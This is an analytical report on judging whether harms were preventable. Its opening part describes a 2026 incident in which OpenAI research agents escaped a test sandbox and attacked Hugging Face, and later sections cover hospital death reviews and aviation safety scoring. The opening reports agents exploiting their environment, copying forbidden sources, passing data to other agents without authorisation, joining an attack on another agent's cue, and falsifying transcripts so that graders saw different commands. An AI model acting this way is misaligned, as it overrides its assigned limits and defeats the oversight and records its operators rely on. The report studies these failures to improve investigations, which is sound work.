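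Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security controls alone to fail against more capable agents. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident, but the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, recommends checking the risk repeatedly during a long task. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports Alabi's view that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start. Under his approach, an agent's first contact with the internet would have triggered a decision about whether to continue the test.

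OpenAI puts more weight on training. When it reviewed past runs, it found that agents had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings during one training run that contributed to the research model. The training process sometimes rewarded this behaviour. For example, it rewarded an agent that was meant to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but found a way to reach the original and copied it. OpenAI also found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, became more common during training.

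These trends are consistent with training having taught the model to cheat, but they do not show how much of the July behaviour came from that training. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the diagnosis relies on OpenAI's analysis of its own data.

The evidence about impossible tasks is better. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues also conclude that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and the agent that started the main board had an impossible task.

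Removing those 198 tasks would therefore have removed most of the pressure to cheat. It would also have made the test less useful, because some of the tasks may be extremely hard rather than impossible, and OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of its models. Giving agents an approved way to give up would keep the hard tasks in the test, and it worked in Anthropic's replays when the option came early enough. OpenAI is now training its models to report broken tasks and stop safely.

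OpenAI is also training its agents to distrust instructions from other agents. One agent had paused because it recognised that Hugging Face was outside its assignment. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as though it had permission. Without this training, an agent that behaves well alone may still join an attack that others have started.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, reject the focus on the model's behaviour. They argue that people at OpenAI set the goals and limits, and that talk of rogue agents helps the company avoid responsibility. They describe 64 days of operational failures, from the first observation on 26 May until OpenAI shut down the last copy of the research model on 29 July. Their account implies three interventions: clear authority to stop a test,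 a duty to pass warnings upwards, and legal consequences for managers who ignore them.

Only the first 46 of those days came before the breach, so faster action afterwards could have limited the harm but not prevented it. Nguyen and colleagues also list the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under 27 June, but Wijk and colleagues counted them in July, after OpenAI had erased the earlier board. The staff who let the test continue in June may therefore have seen far fewer agents and messages, which would make their decision easier to understand. However, they had already seen agents communicating and moving through the network without permission.

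California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on similar grounds on 16 November. The complaint alleges that the company ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public, and it seeks financial penalties and court orders to change these practices. According to Xinhua, it also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 cases of losing control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Boone reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

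A separate coalition of state attorneys general accuses OpenAI of "releasing" the model without adequate safeguards, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office). OpenAI had used the model only internally, so a rule requiring safety checks before public release would not have applied.

In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos, a professor there, connects the training and management explanations. He argues that models pursue a goal by any available means unless developers train them otherwise, and that competition gives a company little reason to accept safety controls that its rivals don't use. If he is right, a court order or a law that binds every developer would do more than one company's promise to be careful.

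A server with no route to the internet would probably have had the best chance of preventing this break-in, because it did not depend on an alarm, a decision or a well-trained model. A rule requiring staff to stop the tests and find the cause would have had nearly as good a chance, since they had three opportunities to apply it. The effect of better training is harder to estimate, but training could have the widest benefit, because a model that stops when a task is impossible is safer on every server, including those with undiscovered flaws.

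### What limited the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later, so they could not study the warnings in May or the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI did not cover how effective the safeguards were or what fixes OpenAI planned. No outside investigator has published a check of OpenAI's claims about what would have prevented the break-in.

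Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They could not read this much themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. Wijk and colleagues also warn that the agents often adopted the point of view in the transcript they were reading, and say that deliberate deception cannot be ruled out. The team could not question or re-run the research model.

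The agents expected the scoring program to read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to find.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if the logs accurately recorded the output of tools that the agents had already tampered with. A safeguard tested retrospectively on such logs may therefore receive a harmless command in place of a harmful one. However, the agents had to take visible steps to set up the deception, and a good monitor could have flagged those.

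OpenAI could remove confidential information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* before publication, but Wijk and colleagues say they lost nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also credit OpenAI with sharing more data when they asked. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called for full editorial independence and the kind of access the NTSB has after a transport accident.

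### What METR and GovAI ask for

METR had described a fuller kind of investigation in July, before its staff visited OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log cases of agents acting against their users' or developers' intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely. The researchers would have complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. They would also judge whether the company's planned fixes address the causes. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months.

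*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The rules would cover training, testing and internal use. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The brief also recommends that governments specify which data developers must keep, make it easier to trace an agent to its developer, and try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Developers would have to plan fixes, show that they had made them and share the lessons with the industry.

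Of METR's requests, the most useful for intervention modelling is that investigators should be able to run the models and reproduce the behaviour. They could replay the July test in a sealed environment, once without the unsolved tasks, once with the product system prompt and once with an approved way to give up. They would have to run many agents together, because testing agents one at a time would miss the effect of the message board.

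METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and seeing how the model's behaviour changes. OpenAI found that cheating and rewards for cheating appeared in the same training run, but the model might have learned to cheat elsewhere. To find out, developers could train one version with the suspect tasks and one without them, then give both the same test. If the version trained without the tasks attacked outside systems just as often, fixing the tasks would have done little to prevent the break-in. Repeating a large training run would be expensive, so investigators might have to use a smaller model or repeat only the last part of training.

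OpenAI sensibly locked away the research model to contain it, but this also prevented Wijk and colleagues from running these experiments. The company has kept copies in restricted storage, so investigators could still run the experiments if OpenAI gave them access.

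## Hospital deaths: how reliably experts judge that harm was preventable

Nobody simulated a second crew member in Uber's test car, and the June alarm at OpenAI can't be replayed with a stricter rule for the staff who answered it. For measures like these, investigators usually ask experts to read the record and judge whether the measure would have helped. Hospitals have done this for decades with the records of patients who died, and researchers have tested how well the experts agree.

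In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed 44,000 to 98,000 Americans a year. The estimate came from doctors' reviews of medical records. According to *How many deaths are due to medical error*, the studies behind it had not formally tested how reliably doctors judge what is preventable.

### One set of records, several answers

Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published such a test in the medical journal JAMA in 2001, using deaths from 1995 and 1996 at seven hospitals for US military veterans. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, including Hofer, reanalysed the data and described the design in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (2016). Of the 179 deaths first sampled, 111 remained after excluding patients who had come in for comfort care or had advanced cancer, and two miscoded cases. Deaths that followed a possible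 adverse event were over-represented, because the wider project was looking for signs of harm in laboratory results.

Thirteen or fourteen practising physicians (accounts differ) wrote 383 reviews of these records. They had to judge whether better care could have prevented the death, choosing one of five answers from "definitely yes" to "definitely not". They then had to estimate the percentage likelihood of prevention "if care had been optimal", which amounts to estimating the probability of necessity. They answered "definitely yes" twice, "probably yes" 31 times and "uncertain" 65 times. The other 285 answers were "probably not" or "definitely not".

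The published results appear in KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. The table combines them with two figures from the reanalysis:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Deaths that optimal care could at least possibly have prevented | 22.7% |
| Deaths rated "probably" or "definitely" preventable | 6% |
| The same, after a statistical correction for disagreement | Under 1% |
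| Patients who would have lived at least three months in good health with optimal care | 0.5% |
| Average of the physicians' percentage estimates | 12.4% |

The highest figure, 22.7%, is about 45 times the lowest, 0.5%, although all five come from the same records. The figures fall partly because the wording gets stricter, but also because the physicians disagreed with one another and many of the patients would have died soon whatever their care.

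Other reviews show the same effect of prognosis. *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues, 2017) classed 31 of 480 deaths at an Ottawa hospital as possibly preventable. Only five of the 31 were patients whom at least half of the reviewers expected to be alive three months later. Medical Xpress (2020) reports an estimate that about 7,150 previously healthy people die preventable deaths in US hospitals each year, and that the other preventable deaths are among patients with less than three months to live.

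Lucian Leape, who helped write the Institute of Medicine's report, argues in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really* (Leape, 2001) that prognosis should not count at all. He says the purpose of analysing accidents is to protect later patients, so an error matters just as much if its victim was already dying. He is right that the error should be fixed regardless of the victim's prognosis, since the next patient may be young and otherwise healthy. But prognosis still matters for estimating how much harm past errors did. AI incidents raise the same issue. Lemkin recovered the database that Replit's agent deleted, but another user might have had no working backup.

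Leape also objected that the sample was small and unrepresentative. Forty-nine of the deaths had only one review, and the 6% amounts to about seven patients. But he noted that 6% was close to the 8% in an older study that the Institute of Medicine used for its figures. The two sides disagreed mainly about how to count the reviewers' judgments.

### Why averaging reviewers lowers the count

In the veterans' data, differences between the deaths accounted for only 23% of the variation in physicians' five-point ratings. Another 17% arose because some physicians were generally harsher than others. The remaining 60% was inconsistency, such as one physician reacting unusually strongly to one record.

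This inconsistency inflates the count because preventable deaths are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a very large panel would on average call 20 of 1,000 deaths preventable. A single reviewer recognises 70% of those 20 and wrongly calls 5% of the other 980 preventable:

deaths called preventable by one reviewer = 0.70 × 20 + 0.05 × 980 = 14 + 49 = 63

The reviewer's count is three times the true number. The errors do not cancel out, because the reviewer can wrongly add any of 980 deaths but can miss only 20. If three such reviewers judge each death independently and the majority decides, they recognise a preventable death 78% of the time and wrongly call another death preventable only 0.7% of the time. The count falls to about 23, of which about 16 are preventable deaths and 7 are errors.

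Real reviewers are often less consistent than this. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) calculated that a majority of three can still overstate the rate by 50% to 100%. The benefit of adding reviewers follows a standard formula, in which r is the reliability of one review, meaning the share of the variation that reflects real differences between cases:

reliability of the average of n reviews = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

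When r is 0.25, averaging three reviews gives a reliability of 0.5, and averaging 12 raises it to 0.8, the level that Manaseki-Holland and colleagues suggest for a decision about a single death.

Averaging reviewers' ratings lowers the number of deaths that pass the 50% mark, but it does not lower the average rating. If four reviewers put the chance of prevention at 10%, 10%, 10% and 70%, one of them would count the death as preventable. Their average of 25% is well below the mark but still adds a quarter of a death to the expected total. The reanalysis shows the same pattern in 191 British deaths. Correcting for disagreement moved the median rating only from 10% to 11%, but it narrowed the middle half of the ratings from 3–28% to 7–18%.

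Intervention modelling adds up probabilities, so disagreement between experts is not in itself a reason to reduce its totals. In *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015) consider 100 deaths that each had a 20% chance of prevention. Better care would have prevented about 20 of them, but a rule that counts only deaths with more than a 50% chance counts none. If each had a 60% chance, the rule counts all 100 instead of 60. Taken at face value, the average chance of 12.4% in the veterans' data means that optimal care would have prevented roughly 14 of the 111 deaths, even though almost none of them was more likely than not to be preventable.

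The estimate also depends on how reviewers' judgments are averaged. Leape's statistical advisers criticised Hayward and Hofer for averaging on a log-odds scale, which gives more weight to differences between very small probabilities. If one reviewer says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, while the log-odds average is about 9%. The lower figure makes sense if both reviewers are making random errors around one true value, but it may be much too low if one reviewer noticed something the other missed.

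### Agreement in later reviews

The largest of these reviews, *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), covered 3,400 deaths at 34 English hospital trusts. Sixty-seven experienced doctors read the records and judged 123 deaths (3.6%) more likely than not to have been avoidable, and only four definitely avoidable.

Two doctors independently reviewed 486 of the records. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When only 3.6% of deaths count as avoidable, a kappa of 0.45 means that a second doctor would confirm a colleague's finding of avoidability a little under half the time. The doctors reached this level of agreement after a day's training, written guidance and a discussion with an expert reviewer of every death that seemed at all avoidable.

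The share of avoidable deaths also fell from 5.2% in 2009 to 3.0% in 2012–13. Better care may explain some of the fall, but Hogan and colleagues list other possibilities, including sicker patients, a reworded question and a growing reluctance to criticise other doctors. A company that changed its incident form could likewise see its share of "preventable" incidents fall without becoming safer.

Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies and found kappas between 0.10 and 0.50 for judgments of whether a death was preventable. They calculate that at a kappa of 0.35, a decision with serious consequences would need 8 to 17 reviews of the same case. The Ottawa study's single-review reliability was 0.14, near the bottom of the range, even though four reviewers assessed each death from the same structured summary.

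In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, reviewers showed good agreement on whether medical care had injured a patient but only fair agreement on whether the injury was preventable. Someone investigating an AI incident might therefore trust experts more on whether an agent exceeded its permissions than on whether a confirmation prompt would have stopped it.

Judgements vary between organisations as well as between individuals. English health trusts must publish how many deaths they think were probably due to problems in care. In the first year, their figures ranged from 0% to 13%, according to *NHS ‘Learning from Deaths’ reports*, and 22 trusts gave no figure. Some of that range may reflect real differences in care, but the trusts judged their own care and did not all use the same method.

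### Knowing how it ended

Adding reviewers cannot remove an error that they all share, and everyone who reviews a hospital death knows that the patient died. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiment on how knowing an outcome affects judgement. People read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group saw four possible outcomes and estimated the probability of each. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence that named one of the outcomes as the true one.

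People who had not read that sentence gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons, people rated an outcome as more likely when they were told it had happened, whether or not it really had. Their estimates rose by an average of 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as though they did not know the outcome, but they could not fully set it aside.

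Direct replications of the finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists a success with 890 participants in 2021 and failures in 2024 and 2025. Related evidence from medicine is consistent with the original finding. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors scored the trainees' reasoning in short written cases. They gave an average of 6.26 out of ten when the last sentence reported a good outcome and 5.25 when it reported a bad one, with the rest of the case unchanged.

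Neither experiment measured preventability, and hindsight could bias that judgement in either direction. A reviewer may think that the doctors should have seen the death coming, or may see it as inevitable. Kobewka and colleagues expect the first effect to be stronger, because a reviewer who knows that the patient died is readier to blame an error that did no harm. If knowing the outcome doubled the odds of preventability, as it doubled the odds in Fischhoff's experiment, a rating of 50% would have been 33% without it. Leape suspected the opposite bias in the veterans' study, because he thought that many doctors disliked the published figures on medical error and wanted to show that things were not so bad.

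### "If only they had"

Resilience engineering, a school of safety research associated with Richard Cook, Sidney Dekker and others, studies how people keep complicated systems working. Its followers object to asking whether a harm was preventable. "If only the doctor had ordered the scan" describes events that did not happen, and an investigator can write any number of such sentences about one event. Herzberg would probably have lived if she had used a crosswalk, if the operator had looked up or if Uber had kept two people in the car. Each of these may be true, but none explains why the people involved acted as they did.

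Dekker (2017) contrasts an older view, in which "human error" is the conclusion of an investigation, with a newer one, in which it is the starting point and the investigator should go on to ask how the error was connected to people's tools, tasks and surroundings. In *The problem with counterfactuals*, a post on Surfing Complexity, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein applies this to computer failures. An investigator might say that a team should have read its email alerts, when perhaps nine out of ten of those alerts required no action and the team had learned to ignore them. Hochstein thinks counterfactuals are comforting but actively harmful, because they let investigators stop before they find such explanations.

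Investigators' methods limit what they find. Every investigation manual assumes some model of how accidents happen, and investigators tend to report the kinds of causes that the model includes. Those causes then become the list of things to fix. Safety researchers call these two steps "what you look for is what you find" and "what you find is what you fix". *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg, 2010) adds that considerations other than the causes also influence which remedies investigators recommend. Hospital reviews have the same limitation. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues report that the methods in their 23 studies did not consider human or environmental factors. A doctor who judges whether "better care" would have saved a patient may never consider whether the ward had enough nurses.

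Hochstein's objection works well against careless counterfactuals but is too broad as a general rule. Once the team learns that most of its alerts are useless, it will presumably remove the useless ones, but it has a reason to do so only if it believes that people would then read the rest, which is also a counterfactual. Anyone choosing between two safety measures has to compare what would happen with each. The objection does show that a counterfactual should name a measure someone could have put in place beforehand, as "if the system had sent a tenth as many alerts" does and "if they had paid attention" does not. Hochstein's preferred question, why the action made sense at the time, is often the best way to find such measures. For example, if OpenAI's responders in June saw only part of the agents' activity, they needed better information as well as stricter rules.

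Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues accept the criticisms of ordinary "but for" reasoning but think formal models can answer them. They illustrate this with an imaginary building fire in which the sprinklers failed. In their example, the model shows little benefit from working sprinklers alone, though an investigator might have stopped at "if only the sprinklers had worked". The analysts then vary the other factors, find that the alarm has the most influence, and test the alarm and sprinklers together. They also look for changes that would have made the fire worse, which can reveal dangers that were barely apparent in the real event.

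A critic who thinks the sprinklers mattered more can change the relevant probability in the model and see whether the conclusion still holds. Nobody can do this with a verdict that a reviewer hasn't written down the reasoning for. The model still depends on judgement, because someone has to decide which factors to include. If experts supply the probabilities after the fire, hindsight can affect them too.

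### Reducing the error

A panel of about a dozen independent reviewers is a reasonable target for judging one serious incident. A few reviews per incident are enough when estimating across many incidents, because errors in individual cases partly average out. Reviewers should have no stake in the answer. Hogan and colleagues sent doctors only to trusts they had no previous connection with, and an AI company could send its records to outside reviewers.

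Each reviewer should give a probability, and the analyst should keep it instead of converting it to a yes or no. This matters more than the choice of scale, since Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found five-point and percentage ratings about equally reliable. The expert scores that aviation bodies use need the same care.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers deals with hindsight bias more directly than telling them to ignore it. An investigator can cut an AI agent's log just before the harmful action and ask reviewers how likely harm is with and without the proposed measure. The reviewers should also see logs of runs in which nothing went wrong, or they will soon guess that every log ends badly. *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias* (Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used a similar approach, giving different groups of doctors versions of a psychiatric case that ended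 in suicide, homicide or no incident.

Uneventful cases also show whether a supposed cause is really unusual, and Hogan and colleagues suggest comparing the records of patients who died with those of patients who survived. Suppose that reviewers find an ignored warning in 80% of incidents. It looks like the main cause until they find one in 70% of uneventful runs too. If incidents are rare and the runs are otherwise alike, the share of incidents that ending the habit would prevent is:

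(0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = one third

Manaseki-Holland and colleagues doubt that reviewers' ratings can be turned into real probabilities. They would ask reviewers only how good the care was, because nobody has shown that patients given a 20% chance of surviving with better care would in fact have survived one time in five. Hospitals cannot test this because they cannot treat a dead patient again, but investigators of AI agents can sometimes replay an incident. They could ask experts to predict the results of replays like Anthropic's and then check the predictions. If measures that the experts rated at 60% worked in about 60% of replays, their ratings would deserve more trust for incidents that nobody can re-run.

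## Airline accidents: scoring each safety measure against each past crash

Since the late 1990s, US airline safety experts have estimated how well each of a long list of specific measures would have worked against past crashes. Their question was narrower than that of hospital reviewers, who usually judged whether better care in general would have saved a patient. The industry and its regulator used the estimates to decide what to install, teach and require.

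In July 1996 a Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island, killing everyone on board. A White House commission set up that August called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years (Matthews, *A Stellar CAST*, 2007). Boeing, the airlines' trade association and the main pilots' union had already started their own safety group, which merged with the government's effort in 1998 (Bozin, *Commercial Aviation Safety Team*). The resulting Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and Airbus, adopted the goal of an 80% cut for US airlines by 2007.

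The goal was ambitious partly because people were flying more. US commercial aviation averaged six fatal accidents a year in 1994–96, according to *Aviation Safety* (2000), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. At the same accident rate, the expected growth in flying would have raised that to nine by 2007. Cutting the rate by 80% would leave about two.

### From a crash to a score

One group of experts reads the official investigation reports, breaks each crash into a sequence of events, and lists the problems that contributed to it and the measures that might have dealt with them. Another group then works out whether airlines, manufacturers and regulators could realistically adopt those measures.

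The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) applies this method to crashes during approach and landing. It proposes 192 measures and rates 171 of them. Each rating combines three judgements, each scored from 0 to 6. "Power" is how well the measure would have prevented the accident if it had worked as intended. "Confidence" is how strongly the experts believe it would work that way in practice. "Applicability" is how much the problem will matter on future flights.

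overall effectiveness = power × (confidence / 6) × (applicability / 6)

The published scores fit this formula. With whole-number ratings, it can produce only 15 different values above 1.6, and every rated measure above the team's cutoff has one of those values. For example, a score of 5 can only come from two ratings of 6 and one of 5.

Each score appears to be a single judgement, because an average over many accidents would rarely equal one of those 15 values. If so, a measure that would have stopped six of the crashes ranked no higher for it than one that would have stopped a single crash, unless the experts accounted for the number of crashes under applicability.

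The second group rated each measure's feasibility from 1 to 3, averaging six ratings for technical, financial, operational, regulatory and social obstacles and for the time required. It then multiplied effectiveness by feasibility. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the critical items first on checklists | 5 | 2.8 | 14.2 |
| Fit terrain warning systems to all aircraft | 5 | 2.2 | 10.8 |
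| Set rules for abandoning an unstable approach | 4 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| Add automatic altitude callouts on final approach | 2.8 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Require crews to climb at once after a terrain warning | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

(The products use unrounded ratings, so some differ slightly from what the table's figures give.)

The team gave priority to any project with at least one measure that scored 5.1 or higher, and 13 of the 20 projects qualified. An earlier group working on crashes into terrain had already dealt with several of these, including terrain warnings. The five new projects covered aircraft design, crew training, cockpit equipment, maintenance and safety culture.

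Cost has little influence on this ranking because it is one of six parts of feasibility. If a measure's financial rating fell from the best score to the worst, its overall score might drop by 13%, from 2.5 to 2.17. That weighting is reasonable for a first sift of 192 ideas, but the ranking doesn't show which measure removes the most risk per dollar.

### One crash and one measure

Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* lists Kenya Airways Flight 507 among the crashes the team studied. The Boeing 737 took off from Douala, Cameroon, at night in stormy weather in May 2007. The captain apparently believed the autopilot was engaged, but it was not, and the aircraft rolled slowly to the right until a warning sounded. The captain first turned the control wheel further right, then made confused corrections. The crash killed all 114 people on board.

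The aircraft already had an alarm, and it worked. A later team recommended a better one for new designs, which warns of a steep bank and also guides the pilot in recovering from it. The following scores for that measure are invented. Power might be 5, because the guidance addresses the captain's confusion directly. Confidence might be 4, because a disoriented pilot may not trust a display, and applicability might also be 4:

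overall effectiveness = 5 × (4 / 6) × (4 / 6) = 2.2

With a feasibility of 2.5, the product is 5.6, which would have passed the cutoff of 4.7 in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Airplane State Awareness Joint Safety Implementation Team Final Report* (2014). That report examined 18 accidents and incidents in which crews lost track of the aircraft's attitude or speed.

An estimate of whether the measure would have saved Flight 507 leaves out applicability, which concerns later flights. Multiplying the other two scores gives 5/6 × 4/6, or 0.56. Treating that as a 56% chance of prevention assumes that the experts' scales behave like probabilities, and hospital reviews give little reason to assume this without testing it.

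### Severity, adoption and cost

Ranking the measures doesn't show how much safer flying will become. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team has a separate group, the Joint Implementation Measurement Data Analysis Team, that tracks whether airlines adopt the measures and estimates how much risk they remove.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) measures severity in full planeloads of people killed, so a crash that kills half the people on board counts as 0.5. In total, 65 accidents that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft add up to only 13.9 planeloads, which means most of them contribute very little. On this scale, a modest chance of preventing a crash like Flight 507 can count for more than the certainty of preventing a runway accident that kills one passenger in twenty.

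Adoption matters just as much. Suppose the improved bank warning, at 0.56, is on 30% of flights. It then removes 0.56 × 0.3 = 0.17 of a planeload for each crash like Flight 507. Suppose also that better training would prevent 40% of such crashes and reaches 90% of flights, which removes 0.36. Adding the two gives 0.53, but some crashes would have been prevented by either measure. If the measures work independently, the combined figure is:

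1 − (1 − 0.17) × (1 − 0.36) = 0.47

The 2001 charts likewise show the combined effect of all projects separately from the effect of each. They estimate that the five new projects could prevent at most 25% of US approach and landing accidents, or at most 50% together with the earlier projects on terrain. Both estimates assume that everyone adopts all the projects.

The 2014 study also compared benefits with costs. Eighty-one measures passed its cutoff, and the team combined them into 11 recommendations. The team predicted that these would cut the risk of similar US accidents by about 70% by 2018 and 80% by 2025. Most of the reduction over two decades would come from training and airline procedures, because new designs spread slowly through the fleet.

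The team estimated that one US crash with no survivors costs about $1,008 million, using the government's figure of $9.1 million per death. A measure with a 10% chance of preventing one such crash would therefore be worth about $101 million. The team estimated that the whole package was worth six to ten times its cost. If the predicted risk reduction is right, this ratio may be too low, because the team used the highest cost estimates it received and counted only US crashes.

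That prediction is hard to check. If the old level of risk would have produced an average of one such crash per decade, there was a 37% chance of a decade without one, even without any changes. Removing 80% of the risk raises that chance only to 82%, so a crash-free decade is weak evidence that the measures worked.

### Measures that score badly

The 2001 team left 21 measures unrated, including blame-free reporting, sharing safety data between companies and routine analysis of flight recordings. It also left out better maintenance of cockpit voice recorders, noting that this "would not have prevented the subject accidents". That is correct, but the analysts would have had far less to score without the recordings. A rule that AI companies must keep complete logs would also get no credit, because it would not have prevented the incidents being scored. The aviation experts sensibly considered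 such measures separately, and the group working on terrain had already adopted a programme for analysing flight recordings.

A low score can also become outdated. Terrain warning systems compare the aircraft's position with a map of the ground and alert the crew to high ground ahead. By early 2009, no aircraft with a working system had flown into terrain while under its crew's control, according to AeroSafety World (2009). This is good evidence for one of the experts' highest scores, although airlines that installed the system early may have been safer anyway.

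The record ended in July 2010, when an Airbus flown by the Pakistani airline Airblue hit hills near Islamabad while its terrain warning sounded repeatedly. All 152 people on board died. In 2001, the measure requiring crews to climb at once after a terrain warning had received a score of 4.8, just below the cutoff. Fitting the new system probably did offer more benefit than that requirement while many aircraft lacked the system. Once most of the fleet had it, more of the remaining risk lay in how crews responded, so the old scores needed revising.

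Some dangers don't appear in the scores. The team's chart of risk for 2000–2022 has no category for mid-air collisions. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. GAO had warned in 2000 that past accidents might not predict future ones, particularly in a growing industry.

### What fell by 83%

The figure most often quoted for the programme's success comes from the FAA. *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 80% goal, which concerned the rate of fatal accidents. Fatality risk depends on how many of the people on board died, so an accident that kills one passenger out of 150 hardly changes it.

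The result also depends heavily on which years are compared. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9* lists one death on US air carriers in 1998 and three in 2008, so the FAA cannot simply have compared deaths in those two years. Average annual deaths fell 93% between 1994–96 and 2006–08, from 262 to 18. But the average for 1997–99 was only seven, so deaths more than doubled between that period and 2006–08.

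Accident rates are steadier over longer periods. The Flight Safety Foundation reports NTSB figures of 0.030 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for 1983–2000, based on 71 accidents, and 0.006 for 2001–2017, based on 23. The fatal accident rate, which the goal was meant to reduce, therefore fell by 80%. This shows that the improvement was large and lasting, but not whether the industry met its deadline.

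### How much credit the programme deserves

The FAA attributes the 83% fall to the programme. NHTSA (2016) credits the work of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", which is more defensible. In 2003 the pilots' union, ALPA, asked which of many changes had improved the accident rate. The candidates in its *Safer Skies* include new crew training methods, safety directors at every airline, voluntary reporting schemes and the team itself. Some of these overlap, since the team recommended better training and a stronger role for safety directors.

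Estimating the programme's effect requires a baseline, which is the risk passengers would have faced without it. Bozin writes that the worldwide rate of accidents that destroyed an aircraft had been stable for ten years before the team began. If US risk would otherwise have stayed level too, the programme and everything else that changed while it ran together account for the whole 83% fall.

But Werfelman (2024) describes a study that found the risk of dying on a scheduled flight fell by about half every decade for five decades. The worldwide risk fell from one death per 1.3 million passenger boardings in 1988–97 to one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. On that trend, US risk would have fallen by 50% anyway. The actual fall was 33 percentage points larger, so the trend leaves about 40% of it unexplained, and the programme is only one possible explanation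 for that part.

Subtracting the whole trend may understate the programme's effect, though, because the programme helped to produce that trend. Boeing and Airbus sell the same aircraft everywhere, and the team set out to reduce accidents abroad as well. The programme probably accounts for a substantial share of the fall, but these figures don't support a much more precise estimate.

Evaluating each measure separately would have helped. In 2000, GAO pointed out that fatal accidents were too rare to show whether any single measure worked, and recommended tracking more frequent events as indicators. Only one of the five teams that had started implementing measures had chosen such an indicator. The government bodies involved also had not agreed on how to measure progress towards the 80% goal.

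### What aviation has and AI lacks

An AI company could copy the scoring method and produce a ranking within a week, with a dozen experts, a list of incidents and a list of safeguards. The ranking would be much less useful than aviation's, because the airline experts could rely on several things that AI mostly lacks.

The airline studies began with official reports by investigators who did not work for the airline or the manufacturer. Similar reports exist for a few self-driving car crashes, such as the one in Tempe, but OpenAI limited what outsiders could examine after the Hugging Face break-in.

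Aviation also has recordings of flights on which nothing went wrong. In the 2014 study, crews did not properly follow standard procedures in 15 of the 18 events. Airlines can check their flight data to see whether this is also common on ordinary flights, and one of the study's 11 recommendations was to measure it. AI companies often have even more detailed records of ordinary sessions, but they rarely share them with competitors or outside researchers.

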